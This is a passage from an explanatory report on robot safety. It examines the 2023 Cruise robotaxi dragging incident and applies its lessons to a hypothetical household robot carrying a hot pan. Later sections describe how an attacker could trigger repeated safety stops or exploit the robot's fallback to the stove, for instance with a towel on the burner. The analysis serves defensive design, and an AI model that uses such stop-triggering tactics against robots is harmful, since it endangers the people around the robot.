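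The second error was the software's choice of response, which had little to do with reaction speed. The software classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. Had it recognised a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It might have continued for up to 30 metres if the spinning wheel hadn't led it to stop early.

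The car started moving again only 0.05 seconds after it stopped, so the gap between check and action was probably very short. The scene record was wrong because the software lost track of the pedestrian after last classifying her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them, so fresh images alone would not have helped.

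Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. Leaving the lane after a light bump may well be right in moving traffic. But with a person under the car, staying where it first stopped, at 1.78 seconds, would have been much safer than driving on to pull over.

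Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. A person can only act as a safeguard if the machine waits for an answer. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

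Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that the defect might make a car pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary".

The accident suggests that the pan robot can brake on suspicion, but should have positive evidence that the way is clear before any fallback that involves moving, such as backing away or returning to the stove. An empty scene record is not enough evidence if a person has just disappeared from it. The fallback also needs its own monitor, because the Cruise car moved for seven seconds on a wrong assumption until a slipping wheel ended the manoeuvre.

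### Forcing the robot to stop

If a robot stops for people, an attacker can halt it just by stepping into the protective distance, or perhaps by holding up a life-size picture that the person detector accepts. Under the factory rule with the fixed 1.17-metre zone, even colleagues who had no wish to obstruct the robot reduced its progress to 6.8%.

An attacker can make safety stops dangerous by triggering them repeatedly. Suppose each stop delays the pan robot by four seconds, and the attacker lets it move for two seconds between stops. The 15-second carry then takes 43 seconds. If the attacker allows only one second of movement at a time, it takes 71 seconds, which is too long for the household with the 60-second limit on holding a hot pan. The attacker could also choose where the robot stops, such as in the doorway.

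The designer has to decide what happens after a stop. If the robot resumes by itself as soon as the way is clear, an attacker can keep interrupting it indefinitely. If it stays halted until somebody resets it, as it does under SafeGate's monitor, the attacker can end the task by stepping into its path once. A compromise would be to resume after the first one or two interruptions, then abandon the task by putting the pan down at the nearest safe place and calling a member of the household. Making the robot less sensitive after several alarms would be a mistake, because an attacker could use harmless interruptions to lower its sensitivity before a dangerous one.

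An attacker can also exploit the way the robot gives up, however. Anyone who knows that the robot returns to the stove after an alarm can put a tea towel on the burner and then step into the robot's path to trigger an alarm. The return trip is also a plan, and someone may have changed its destination since the last check, so the robot has to look at the burner again before it puts the pan down.
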